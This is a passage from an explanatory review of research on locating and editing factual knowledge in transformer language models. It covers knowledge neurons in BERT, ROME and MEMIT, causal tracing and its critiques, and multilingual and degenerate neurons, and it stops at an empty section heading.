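# The influence of Li Dong's knowledge neurons work on locating and editing facts in language models

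## How knowledge neurons were found and edited in BERT, 2021–2022

A knowledge neuron is a single unit inside a language model that, according to a scoring method, raises the probability of the right answer to a particular factual question. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They looked for facts such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" inside BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A handful of neurons per fact measurably affected BERT's answer, and the researchers changed some answers by altering the weights attached to those neurons, with no further training.

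Language models learn facts from very large amounts of text, and some of those facts are wrong, private or out of date. Retraining a model to fix them is expensive, so it would help a great deal if each fact were stored in a specific place where someone could correct or delete it. Later researchers kept that aim but revised much of the 2021 account of how models store facts. The editing method ROME (2022) works on whole layers instead of single neurons, and *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) concluded that the thesis behind the 2021 work does not adequately explain how models recall facts.

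Damai Dai of Peking University, the first author, did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. Li Dong of Microsoft Research is the second author. The April 2021 version also lists Yaru Hao, Zhifang Sui and Furu Wei. Baobao Chang joined them for the final version, which Dai and colleagues presented in May 2022 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Dublin. The two versions differ in their numbers and in some of their experiments. The final one covers far more facts and adds comparisons.

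### MLP layers as key-value memories

BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into words or pieces of words and represents each as a vector. In BERT-base, the version that Dai and colleagues studied, each vector is a list of 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through 12 blocks. In each block, a self-attention layer lets every position in the text take in information from the other positions, and then an MLP layer works on each position separately. The MLP layer multiplies the vector by one weight matrix to get 3,072 intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Each intermediate value is a neuron, so BERT-base has 36,864 neurons across its 12 blocks.

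BERT learned by filling in missing words, which makes it easy to test on facts. Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, then turned it into a cloze prompt, a sentence with a blank. For example, (Ireland, capital, Dublin) became "The capital of Ireland is ___". Fabio Petroni and colleagues had tested language models this way in 2019, and counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly.

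Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had given a reason to look in the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Leaving out constant terms, they wrote the layer's calculation as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the incoming vector and $f$ is the nonlinear function. The "key" $k_i$ is the set of weights in the first matrix that feeds neuron $i$, and the "value" $v_i$ is the set of weights in the second matrix that the neuron's activation multiplies. An input that matches a key produces a large activation, so the layer adds a large multiple of the corresponding value to its output. The layer works much like a lookup table, except that many entries contribute at once.

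Geva and colleagues tested the analogy on a 16-layer model that predicts the next word of Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows. The researchers then turned each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the passage that activated its key most. In the upper layers, the two matched in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

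This evidence is about patterns such as "television shows", which are quite different from facts such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual neuron in it. These findings do not imply that four or five neurons should carry a fact; Dai and colleagues added that hypothesis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description as one interpretation of MLP layers, in a comparison with a newer tool for finding meaningful features in a network.

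### How knowledge attribution scores a neuron

To pick out neurons, Dai and colleagues adapted a method from *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper that three of them had co-written. Hao and colleagues wanted to know which attention links between words matter most to BERT's decisions. They found that large attention weights were an unreliable guide, so they used integrated gradients, a technique that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017. It moves a quantity gradually from zero to its actual value and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. When Hao and colleagues removed only the two highest-scoring attention heads from each layer, BERT's accuracy collapsed.

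Knowledge attribution applies this technique to MLP neurons. Take one prompt and one neuron. Let $\bar w$ be the neuron's normal activation on that prompt, and let $P(w)$ be the probability that BERT gives the correct answer when the activation is held at $w$. The neuron's score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1 P'(\alpha\bar w)\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the slope of the probability at every point. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with a sum over 20 equal steps, the same number Hao and colleagues had used.

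Written like this, the integral has a simple answer. The derivative of $P(\alpha\bar w)$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $\bar w P'(\alpha\bar w)$, so integrating it from 0 to 1 gives

$$\mathrm{Attr}=P(\bar w)-P(0)$$

The score is the answer's normal probability minus its probability when the model is run again with that one neuron set to zero. In a hypothetical example, if BERT normally gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.62 but gives it 0.41 with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21.

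The running time suggests that Dai and colleagues computed something slightly different. Moving one neuron at a time in 20 steps would take about 737,000 gradient calculations per prompt, but they needed only 13.3 seconds on average for a fact with nine prompts, or roughly 1.5 seconds per prompt. Hao and colleagues, who scaled all the attention weights in a layer together and computed all the gradients at once, needed about one second for a passage of 128 tokens. Doing the same with neurons would take only 240 calculations per prompt, which fits the reported time much better. But each neuron's score would then be its share of the probability lost when all 3,072 neurons in the layer are set to zero. That share can be larger or smaller than the effect of switching off the neuron alone.

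A high score on one prompt may also reflect the wording more than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore scored the neurons on several paraphrases and, for each one, kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score. They then discarded neurons that were kept for too few of the paraphrases, reasoning that different wordings share the fact but little else. For each relation, they adjusted how many paraphrases were required until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five. The small number of neurons per fact is thus partly a product of the settings and is weak evidence of how widely BERT spreads a fact.

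### Tests on BERT-base

The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote varied templates for each relation, such as "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[X] is a product of [Y]". Dai and colleagues used the 34 relations with at least four templates, which gave them 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts. As a baseline, they also selected neurons by activation alone, regardless of their effect on the answer.

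Knowledge attribution picked out 4.13 neurons per fact on average, most of them in BERT's top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The baseline was clearly less selective. It picked out 3.96 neurons per fact, of which 2.85 were shared between facts with the same relation and 1.92 between facts with different relations. Even with knowledge attribution, two facts with the same relation shared more than a quarter of their neurons on average, which suggests that some neurons respond to the relation as a whole. Some neurons also appear across relations. In the April 2021 version's examples, neuron 1,122 of the tenth MLP layer appears both for Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and for Vienna as the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik. Both answers are capital cities, and the neuron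 may have more to do with that than with either fact.

When the researchers set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29.03% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31.17%. The same operations on the baseline's neurons lowered it by 1.47% and 1.27%, respectively. These are relative changes, so on average the correct answer kept most of its probability even with its knowledge neurons set to zero. A probability of 0.60, for example, would fall to about 0.43, and BERT might well still give that answer.

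The suppression result is also less surprising than it looks. If a neuron's score equals or roughly tracks how much the probability falls when that neuron is set to zero, then setting high-scoring neurons to zero should lower the probability, and ParaRel supplied the prompts for both finding and testing the neurons. The effect on other facts is more informative, because the selection method does not guarantee that it will be small. In the first version, which used somewhat different thresholds and found 5.99 neurons per fact, suppression cut the probability of the target facts by 37.03% and that of unrelated facts by only 0.39%. An independent replication, the open-source project *knowledge neurons*, got broadly similar results on a slightly different BERT model, with a little more effect on unrelated facts. Its developers suspected that this was because their sampling could have paired a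 fact with another wording of itself. They also extended the method to GPT-style models, which predict the next word instead of filling a blank.

Dai and colleagues used the Bing search engine to collect prompts that had played no part in selecting the neurons. They collected 210,217 texts that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, and 266,020 chosen only for mentioning the subject. When the object was blanked out of the texts containing both, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485. Their average was 0.019 on texts chosen for the subject alone and −0.018 on random texts. The baseline's neurons were about equally active on all three (2.472, 2.312 and 2.244).

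Even among texts that contain both names, activation depended on what the sentence was about. For the Dublin fact, it averaged 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". A neuron that responds to the word "capital" would produce the same ranking. The Kuwait and Asia example is harder to explain by a response to one word, because the strongest sentences describe Kuwait as a country in Asia without using the word "continent", while the weakest concern organisations with "Asia" in their names. However, these are a few chosen examples. The web test as a whole shows that the neurons generalise beyond the templates, but not that they are specific to one fact.

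### Updating and erasing

If a neuron's value vector helps to produce the answer "Dublin", changing that vector should change the answer. To replace an old answer $t$ with a new one $t'$, Dai and colleagues edited the value vector $v_i$ of each selected neuron:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i-\lambda_1\mathbf{t}+\lambda_2\mathbf{t}'$$

The bold letters stand for the word embeddings of the two answers, which are the vectors BERT uses to represent those words. The instructions for the researchers' code, *knowledge-neurons*, give the two multipliers as 1 and 8, so the edit subtracts the old answer's embedding once and adds eight times the new answer's embedding. To limit damage to neighbouring facts, the researchers first dropped any neuron that belonged to 10% or more of the facts with the same relation.

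The April 2021 version gave only three examples of such updates, all of which corrected an error. BERT had completed "The official language of Haiti is" with "English", and after the edit it answered "French". Three examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and because each edit corrected an error, the new answer may already have been a close second. Evan Hubinger, in a post also called *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, wrote on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that the paper was probably the most exciting machine learning paper he had read that year. He later added "maybe not", and called a sceptical reply quite reasonable.

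The final version of the paper added a proper test of editing, in which Dai and colleagues took ten random facts from each relation and tried to replace each answer with a random one of the same type, such as another city. Editing the knowledge neurons changed BERT's top answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended answer in 34.4%. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but the edit still failed about two times in three, and in roughly one case in seven it changed BERT's answer to an unintended one.

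Random neurons are a weak comparison here. Many of them are barely active on the prompt, so editing their value vectors hardly changes the output. Adding eight times a word's embedding to the value vector of any strongly active neuron might push BERT towards that word, whether or not the neuron stored the fact. Neurons that were just as active but had low attribution scores would have been a better control.

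The researchers measured the side effects of the edits with perplexity, which rises as a model becomes worse at predicting the right words. On other facts with the same relation, perplexity rose by 8.4 after edits to knowledge neurons and by 10.1 after edits to random ones. On facts with different relations, it rose by 7.2 after edits to knowledge neurons and by 4.3 after edits to random ones, so the targeted edits did more damage there.

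Erasing worked on a whole relation at a time. Dai and colleagues found the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of a relation's facts and set their value vectors to zero. They tried this on four relations that often carry personal information:

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Rise on that relation | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 before, 2,996 after | 106.6% | 1.1% |
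| Country of citizenship | 28 before, 38.3 after | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 before, 5,202 after | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 before, 140 after | 141.2% | 10.1% |

Erasure mostly damaged what the researchers targeted. But BERT was already poor at predicting birthplaces, since its initial perplexity of 1,450 is about equivalent to choosing evenly among 1,450 words. The paper's first version, which used a slightly different erasure method, reported accuracy, which is easier to interpret. Accuracy on birthplaces fell from 2.62% to 1.08%. Work location is a better test because BERT's accuracy started higher, at 32.40%. It fell to 12.80%, which left more than a third of the correct answers in place. This is far from adequate for deleting private information, and later work on privacy and bias addressed the problem with other ways of choosing neurons.

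Dai and colleagues called both edits a proof of concept and left precise editing for future work. Their prompts allowed only single-word answers, which ruled out most people's full names. Cloze prompts also test facts in their most explicit form, while ordinary text often only implies them. The researchers left open whether a model can use a stored fact in reasoning. They had not explored how knowledge neurons interact, which matters if a fact depends on many neurons at once. They also worked only with an English model and suggested studying multilingual ones next.

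## ROME and MEMIT move the search from neurons to layers, 2022–2023

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in GPT-style models instead of BERT and built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on what they found. They kept a good deal from Dai and colleagues. They too expected to find facts in the MLP weights, edited those weights to test whether they had found the right place, and took their prompts from ParaRel. Most of the rest changed:

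| | Knowledge neurons | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J |
| How it locates facts | Gradients | Causal tracing |
| What it treats as the memory | Single neurons | A layer's whole second weight matrix |
| Position in the text | The blank, where the answer goes | The last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name |
| Layers | Mostly the top ones | The middle ones |

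The two methods point to different layers partly because they search different positions. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank. Meng and colleagues searched every position and also found strong effects in the top layers at the end of the prompt, where GPT produces its answer. They thought this unsurprising, since information about the answer has to arrive there eventually. Some of BERT's knowledge neurons may therefore help deliver an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved.

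### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses three runs to test which of a model's internal states can restore the correct answer after its input has been corrupted. In the clean run, the model receives a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its internal vectors at every token and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns. In the third run, they add the noise again but replace one vector with its recorded clean version and let the calculation continue. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

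Let $P$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability when the researchers restore the vector $h$. Then

$$\text{total effect}=P-P_*,\qquad \text{indirect effect of }h=P_{*,h}-P_*$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. Adding noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs alone.

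In a further test, they restored a vector but froze the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead made no such difference. This is good evidence that the middle MLP layers add something needed for the answer, but it does not identify a single layer. Restoring one layer's MLP output had almost no effect, so the figures of 6.6 and 1.6 come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at a time, about a fifth of the model's layers.

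Some individual traces also differ from the averages. When GPT-2 XL named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last one. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring such traces, reports that the layer identified also depends on the prompt's wording. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for a prompt beginning "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and layer 20 for a third wording.

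The general region has held up much better in newer models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found strong MLP effects at the subject's last token, in early to middle layers, in LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. They found a much weaker effect in the same place in LLaDA, a diffusion model that starts from a fully masked answer and fills it in over several steps. On the facts that each model predicted most confidently, restoration recovered at most 31.0% of the lost probability in LLaDA and 85.9% in LLaMA-3. Like BERT, LLaDA learned to recover masked words from the text on both sides, so BERT may well have such a region too. Knowledge attribution could not have found it, because it scored only neurons at the blank.

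Gradients may have been less of a problem than Meng and colleagues suggested. They tried integrated gradients on GPT-2 XL and got scattered maps that highlighted neither the subject's last token nor the middle MLP layers. Park and Jo used a simpler gradient score on the output of whole MLP layers and averaged it over many facts. This ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing did, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.98 in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream.

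### ROME's rank-one update

Based on the traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that a middle MLP layer takes in a vector identifying the subject and adds the subject's known properties, and that attention then copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. They tested these ideas by writing new facts into a single layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL.

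ROME treats the layer's second weight matrix, $W$, as an associative memory that returns the value $Wk$ when it receives the key $k$. A key here is the whole list of the layer's neuron activations, whereas Geva and colleagues had one key and one value for each neuron. An edit has three steps:

1. Choose a key $k_*$ for the subject. The researchers run the subject's name through the model after several short random texts and average the activations at its last token.
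2. Choose a value $v_*$ for the new fact. They use gradient descent to find a layer output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a".
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$, while disturbing its response to other keys as little as possible.

For the third step, let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text and let $V=WK$ be the values that the layer currently returns for them. The new matrix $\hat W$ should minimise $\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert^2$ subject to $\hat Wk_*=v_*$. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

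$$\hat WKK^T=VK^T+\Lambda k_*^T$$

Write $C=KK^T$. Since $VK^T=WC$, subtracting it from both sides leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_*^T$. Because $C$ is symmetric, this becomes

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

Substituting $\hat W$ into the constraint gives the formula for $\Lambda$. Its numerator is the difference between the value the layer should return and the value it returns now. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column multiplied by a row. $C$ records how often and how strongly the keys from ordinary text point in each direction. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 sets of activations on Wikipedia text.

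A small example shows what $C$ does. Suppose that

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_*=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer currently returns $(1,1)$ for this key, so the gap is $(2,0)$. $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1/2,1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $3/2$, so $\Lambda=(4/3,0)$. The result is

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2/3&4/3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5/3&4/3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

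The new matrix maps $k_*$ to $(3,1)$, as required. The edit changes the output for the more common key direction, $(1,0)$, by $2/3$ and the output for the rarer one, $(0,1)$, by $4/3$. If both directions were equally common, each output would change by 1.

The 2021 edit has a similar form, but it made the same change to each selected neuron's value vector and left the other neurons alone. ROME adds a multiple of $\Lambda$ to the value vector of every neuron in the layer, and $C^{-1}k_*$ sets the size of each multiple. The larger difference may be in how the two methods choose the vector to write. ROME searches for one that produces the new answer, while the earlier method relied on a word embedding to do so.

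### The comparison on CounterFact

To test edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts derived from ParaRel. One record places the headquarters of Gazi University in Glasgow instead of Ankara. The researchers wanted false facts to which the model assigns a low probability, because inserting these is harder than correcting errors.

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Generalization is the same share on paraphrases. For specificity, the researchers asked about neighbouring subjects, such as other organisations based in Ankara, and counted how often the true answer remained more likely than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one poor result pulls it down sharply. On 7,500 records, with GPT-2 XL, they got these results:

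| Method | Overall score | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 35.6 | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 65.1 | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 66.9 | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge neurons method hardly worked. GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases before editing, and the method raised this by only 6.5 points, to 28.7%. It also lowered specificity by 5.2 points, so it disturbed neighbouring facts almost as much as it changed the intended ones.

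But this was a hard test for a method that Dai and colleagues had designed for BERT. Meng and colleagues used *knowledge neurons*, a reimplementation by the research group EleutherAI, and kept all its default settings, whereas they searched for the best layer for their fine-tuning baselines. EleutherAI's developers had checked their code against the original results only on BERT. Their list of supported models included the smallest GPT-2 but not GPT-2 XL, and their to-do list still included finding a good dataset for evaluating the method on GPT-style models.

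The comparison also changes both where the edit goes and how the researchers choose what to write there. Fine-tuning also reached 100% efficacy, so a model can be made to repeat a new fact without causal tracing. A fairer test of the neurons would have optimised the value vectors of those that knowledge attribution selected. The result shows that the unmodified 2021 method did not transfer to GPT-2 XL, but it is weak evidence about whether individual neurons matter for facts in GPT-style models.

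ROME's advantage over fine-tuning is that its edits generalise to paraphrases with little effect on neighbouring facts. The edits also carry over to free text. After one that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model generated text placing the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica. When Meng and colleagues instead fine-tuned attention weights in a late layer, the model repeated the new fact on the original prompt but failed on other wordings. ROME is limited to changing one fact at a time, and each edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

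### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME to large batches of facts with MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their paper cites the knowledge neurons paper and Kformer, which injects knowledge into MLP layers, as methods that alter small sets of neurons. Li Dong co-wrote both of the cited papers. Like ROME, MEMIT treats the whole matrix as the memory.

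Let $K_1$ hold the keys for all the new facts and $M_1$ the values that the layer should return for them. Instead of requiring an exact match, MEMIT minimises the total squared error on old and new facts together. The resulting change to the original matrix $W_0$ is

$$\Delta=RK_1^T(C_0+K_1K_1^T)^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-W_0K_1$$

$R$ collects the gaps between desired and current values, like the numerator in ROME's formula. $C_0$ plays the part of $C$, but its size now matters, because a larger $C_0$ gives more weight to preserving old associations. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective, with new facts as a strict constraint in ROME and as part of the error to minimise in MEMIT. In the small example above, with $C_0=C$, MEMIT's formula gives

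$$\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.8\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer then returns $(2.2,1)$ for the key instead of $(3,1)$. It goes only 60% of the way and disturbs the other keys less.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8. For each fact, they first find the vector that layer 8 should produce at the subject's last token. They then work upward, editing layer 3 to close one-sixth of the gap between the current vector and the desired one, layer 4 to close one-fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which they edit to close the rest. After each step they recompute the activations, because a change in one layer alters the input to the layers above it.

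After 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy and 88.6% generalization, but specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied one fact after another, scored about 50% on all three, no better than choosing randomly between the two answers. It had worked well for 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. MEMIT also worked on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with 97.2% efficacy and 70.8% specificity. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that long runs of single MEMIT edits keep reducing specificity. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalized slightly better than MEMIT, probably because it enforces an exact match.

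### Tracing and the choice of layer

Both methods work well enough to suggest that causal tracing found where models store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by checking whether editing each fact works best in the layers where its tracing effect is strongest.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of them, tracing effects were strongest outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20. They applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers and measured how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

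They then used regression to see what predicts whether an edit succeeds. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure needs some care because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the layer's influence probably comes from failures at the last layer. But the main finding does not depend on this. Hase and colleagues got similar results with scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, with GPT-2 XL, and with a second dataset. When they also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning on several editing tasks, tracing added at most 3.2 points to the explained variance.

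One of those tasks was erasing a fact by lowering the probability of its correct answer. This is close to what Dai and colleagues hoped to do with private information, but knowing where tracing located the fact still gave almost no help. A link did reappear in a task that Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing, where they added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and edited the model to give the correct answer anyway. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3 additional percentage points of the variance. The effect is statistically significant but small, and it appeared only when the editing task closely resembled tracing. Even here, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

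Hase and colleagues conclude more generally that a successful edit does not show that the chosen location was necessary for the change or the best one available. They cite Dai and colleagues' suppression and amplification of knowledge neurons as one check that cannot settle these questions by itself. The same objection applies to ROME, whose high scores Meng and colleagues had read as support for their account of how models store facts.

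Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. This could explain why an edit can succeed in a layer where the fact does not seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues write: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but if they are, success in layer 18 is very little evidence of where the fact was originally stored. Hase and colleagues did not test the explanation, and they noted one difficulty with it, that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers greatly damages its performance.

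Causal tracing still measures where information about the answer passes through the model's internal vectors. It helped to show that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. But Hase and colleagues' results undermine using a fact's trace to choose which weights to edit. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

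*Moir* (2026), an editing method, still relies on causal tracing to choose a range of layers for each model. Park and Jo used tracing to study recall but chose which layers to edit by trying edits across the model. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best ones to edit (a rank correlation of 0.98). The match was weak in Dream (0.33) because edits still worked in layers well above those with the strongest tracing effects.

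## Knowledge neurons in other languages and under closer tests, 2023–2026

Dai and colleagues had worked only in English and suggested studying multilingual models next. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) examined whether models that can complete the same fact in English and Chinese use the same neurons for both. They used cloze prompts from mLAMA, a multilingual dataset, to study m-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and m-GPT, a GPT-style model that covers 61 languages.

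### Neurons shared by English and Chinese

Chen and colleagues first changed the baseline for integrated gradients. The 2021 method starts each neuron at zero. Theirs replaces one word of the prompt with a token that carries little meaning, such as BERT's mask token, and starts each neuron at its activation $w'$ on the altered prompt. They repeat this for every word, add up the scores and divide by the layer's total. Before that division, moving a single neuron from $w'$ to its original activation $\bar w$ gives a score of $P(\bar w)-P(w')$ for each word, instead of $P(\bar w)-P(0)$. A neuron that is equally active on the original and altered prompts therefore scores zero, even if its activity helps to produce the answer.

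Scores also differ in size between languages, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each. A neuron counts for language $k$ if its score is above a fraction $\tau_k$ of the highest score in that language. The language-independent knowledge neurons are those that count in every language:

$$\mathcal L=\bigcap_k\{\,i:\mathrm{Attr}_k(i)>\tau_k\max_j\mathrm{Attr}_k(j)\,\}$$

In both models these neurons were mainly in the last one or two layers, although m-GPT also had ordinary knowledge neurons in its early and middle layers. The size of the overlap depends on the thresholds, since lower thresholds include more neurons in each set. A shared neuron also may not be specific to one fact. Some of BERT's knowledge neurons had seemed to respond to a whole relation, and a neuron for capital cities in general could easily qualify as a knowledge neuron for "The capital of Tanzania is" in both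 languages.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the use of these neurons with a single edit that changes Tanzania's capital from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma in every language. Their experiments did not write in new answers, however. "Editing" here meant suppressing or enhancing neurons and measuring how the probability of the existing answer changed. The success score is the average change for the target fact divided by the average change for an unrelated fact, added up over the two operations:

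| Neurons changed | m-BERT, English | m-BERT, Chinese | m-GPT, English | m-GPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-independent | 2.359 | 7.175 | 2.542 | 8.868 |
| The other language's | 2.139 | 2.292 | 2.400 | 2.350 |
| Each language's in turn | 3.800 | 4.092 | 4.285 | 3.654 |

A ratio like this can be high because the target fact's probability changed a lot or because the unrelated fact's probability barely changed. If suppression lowers the target's probability by 20%, the ratio is 4 when the unrelated fact's probability falls by 5% and 10 when it falls by 2%. The unrelated fact always came from a different relation, so a neuron that affects facts about every capital city would score well on this measure.

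For Chinese, changing the shared neurons worked much better than changing each language's neurons in turn, but for English it worked clearly worse. Chen and colleagues discuss only the Chinese result, and suggest that several edits in a row may confuse the model. That would not explain why successive edits worked better for English.

### Degenerate knowledge neurons

The same paper describes a second kind of neuron. Suppose a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 barely affects the answer, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five makes the answer's probability fall sharply. Chen and colleagues conclude that both sets store the fact and that either is enough to produce the answer. They call such neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. If they are right, anyone trying to erase a fact would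 have to remove both sets.

Testing every subset takes too long, so the researchers searched only for pairs of single neurons. They kept the neurons that had little effect when suppressed alone, then tested all pairs. They also found such pairs in English-only models, so the pairs are not simply one copy of the fact per language.

But the pattern can appear even when neither neuron is a copy of the other. For example, a model might choose between two answers and give the right one a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score minus the other answer's. If two neurons each add 3 to $s$ and nothing else contributes, the probability is 0.998. Removing one neuron lowers it only to 0.953, so each looks dispensable on its own, but removing both lowers it to 0.500.

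Chen and colleagues also used degenerate neurons to check facts, accepting a statement as true if the neurons' average activation was high enough. For Chinese statements in m-GPT, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.0004 to 0.669, a gain of 167,150%. The baseline accepted every true statement but had a precision of only 0.0002. If the test had one false statement for every true one, as its description suggests, accepting everything would give a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. In that case, the baseline figure is hard to explain, and the new score is no better than accepting everything.

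The group's follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), weakened the finding. It reports that suppressing all the neurons found by the pair method lowered the answer's probability in GPT-2 by only 0.9%. With a new method, which groups neurons by the strength of their connections and allows larger sets, suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the probability by 9.3% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For fact-checking, though, degenerate neurons scored barely higher than ordinary knowledge neurons, with an F1 of 0.508 against 0.500.

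### Where models share facts across languages

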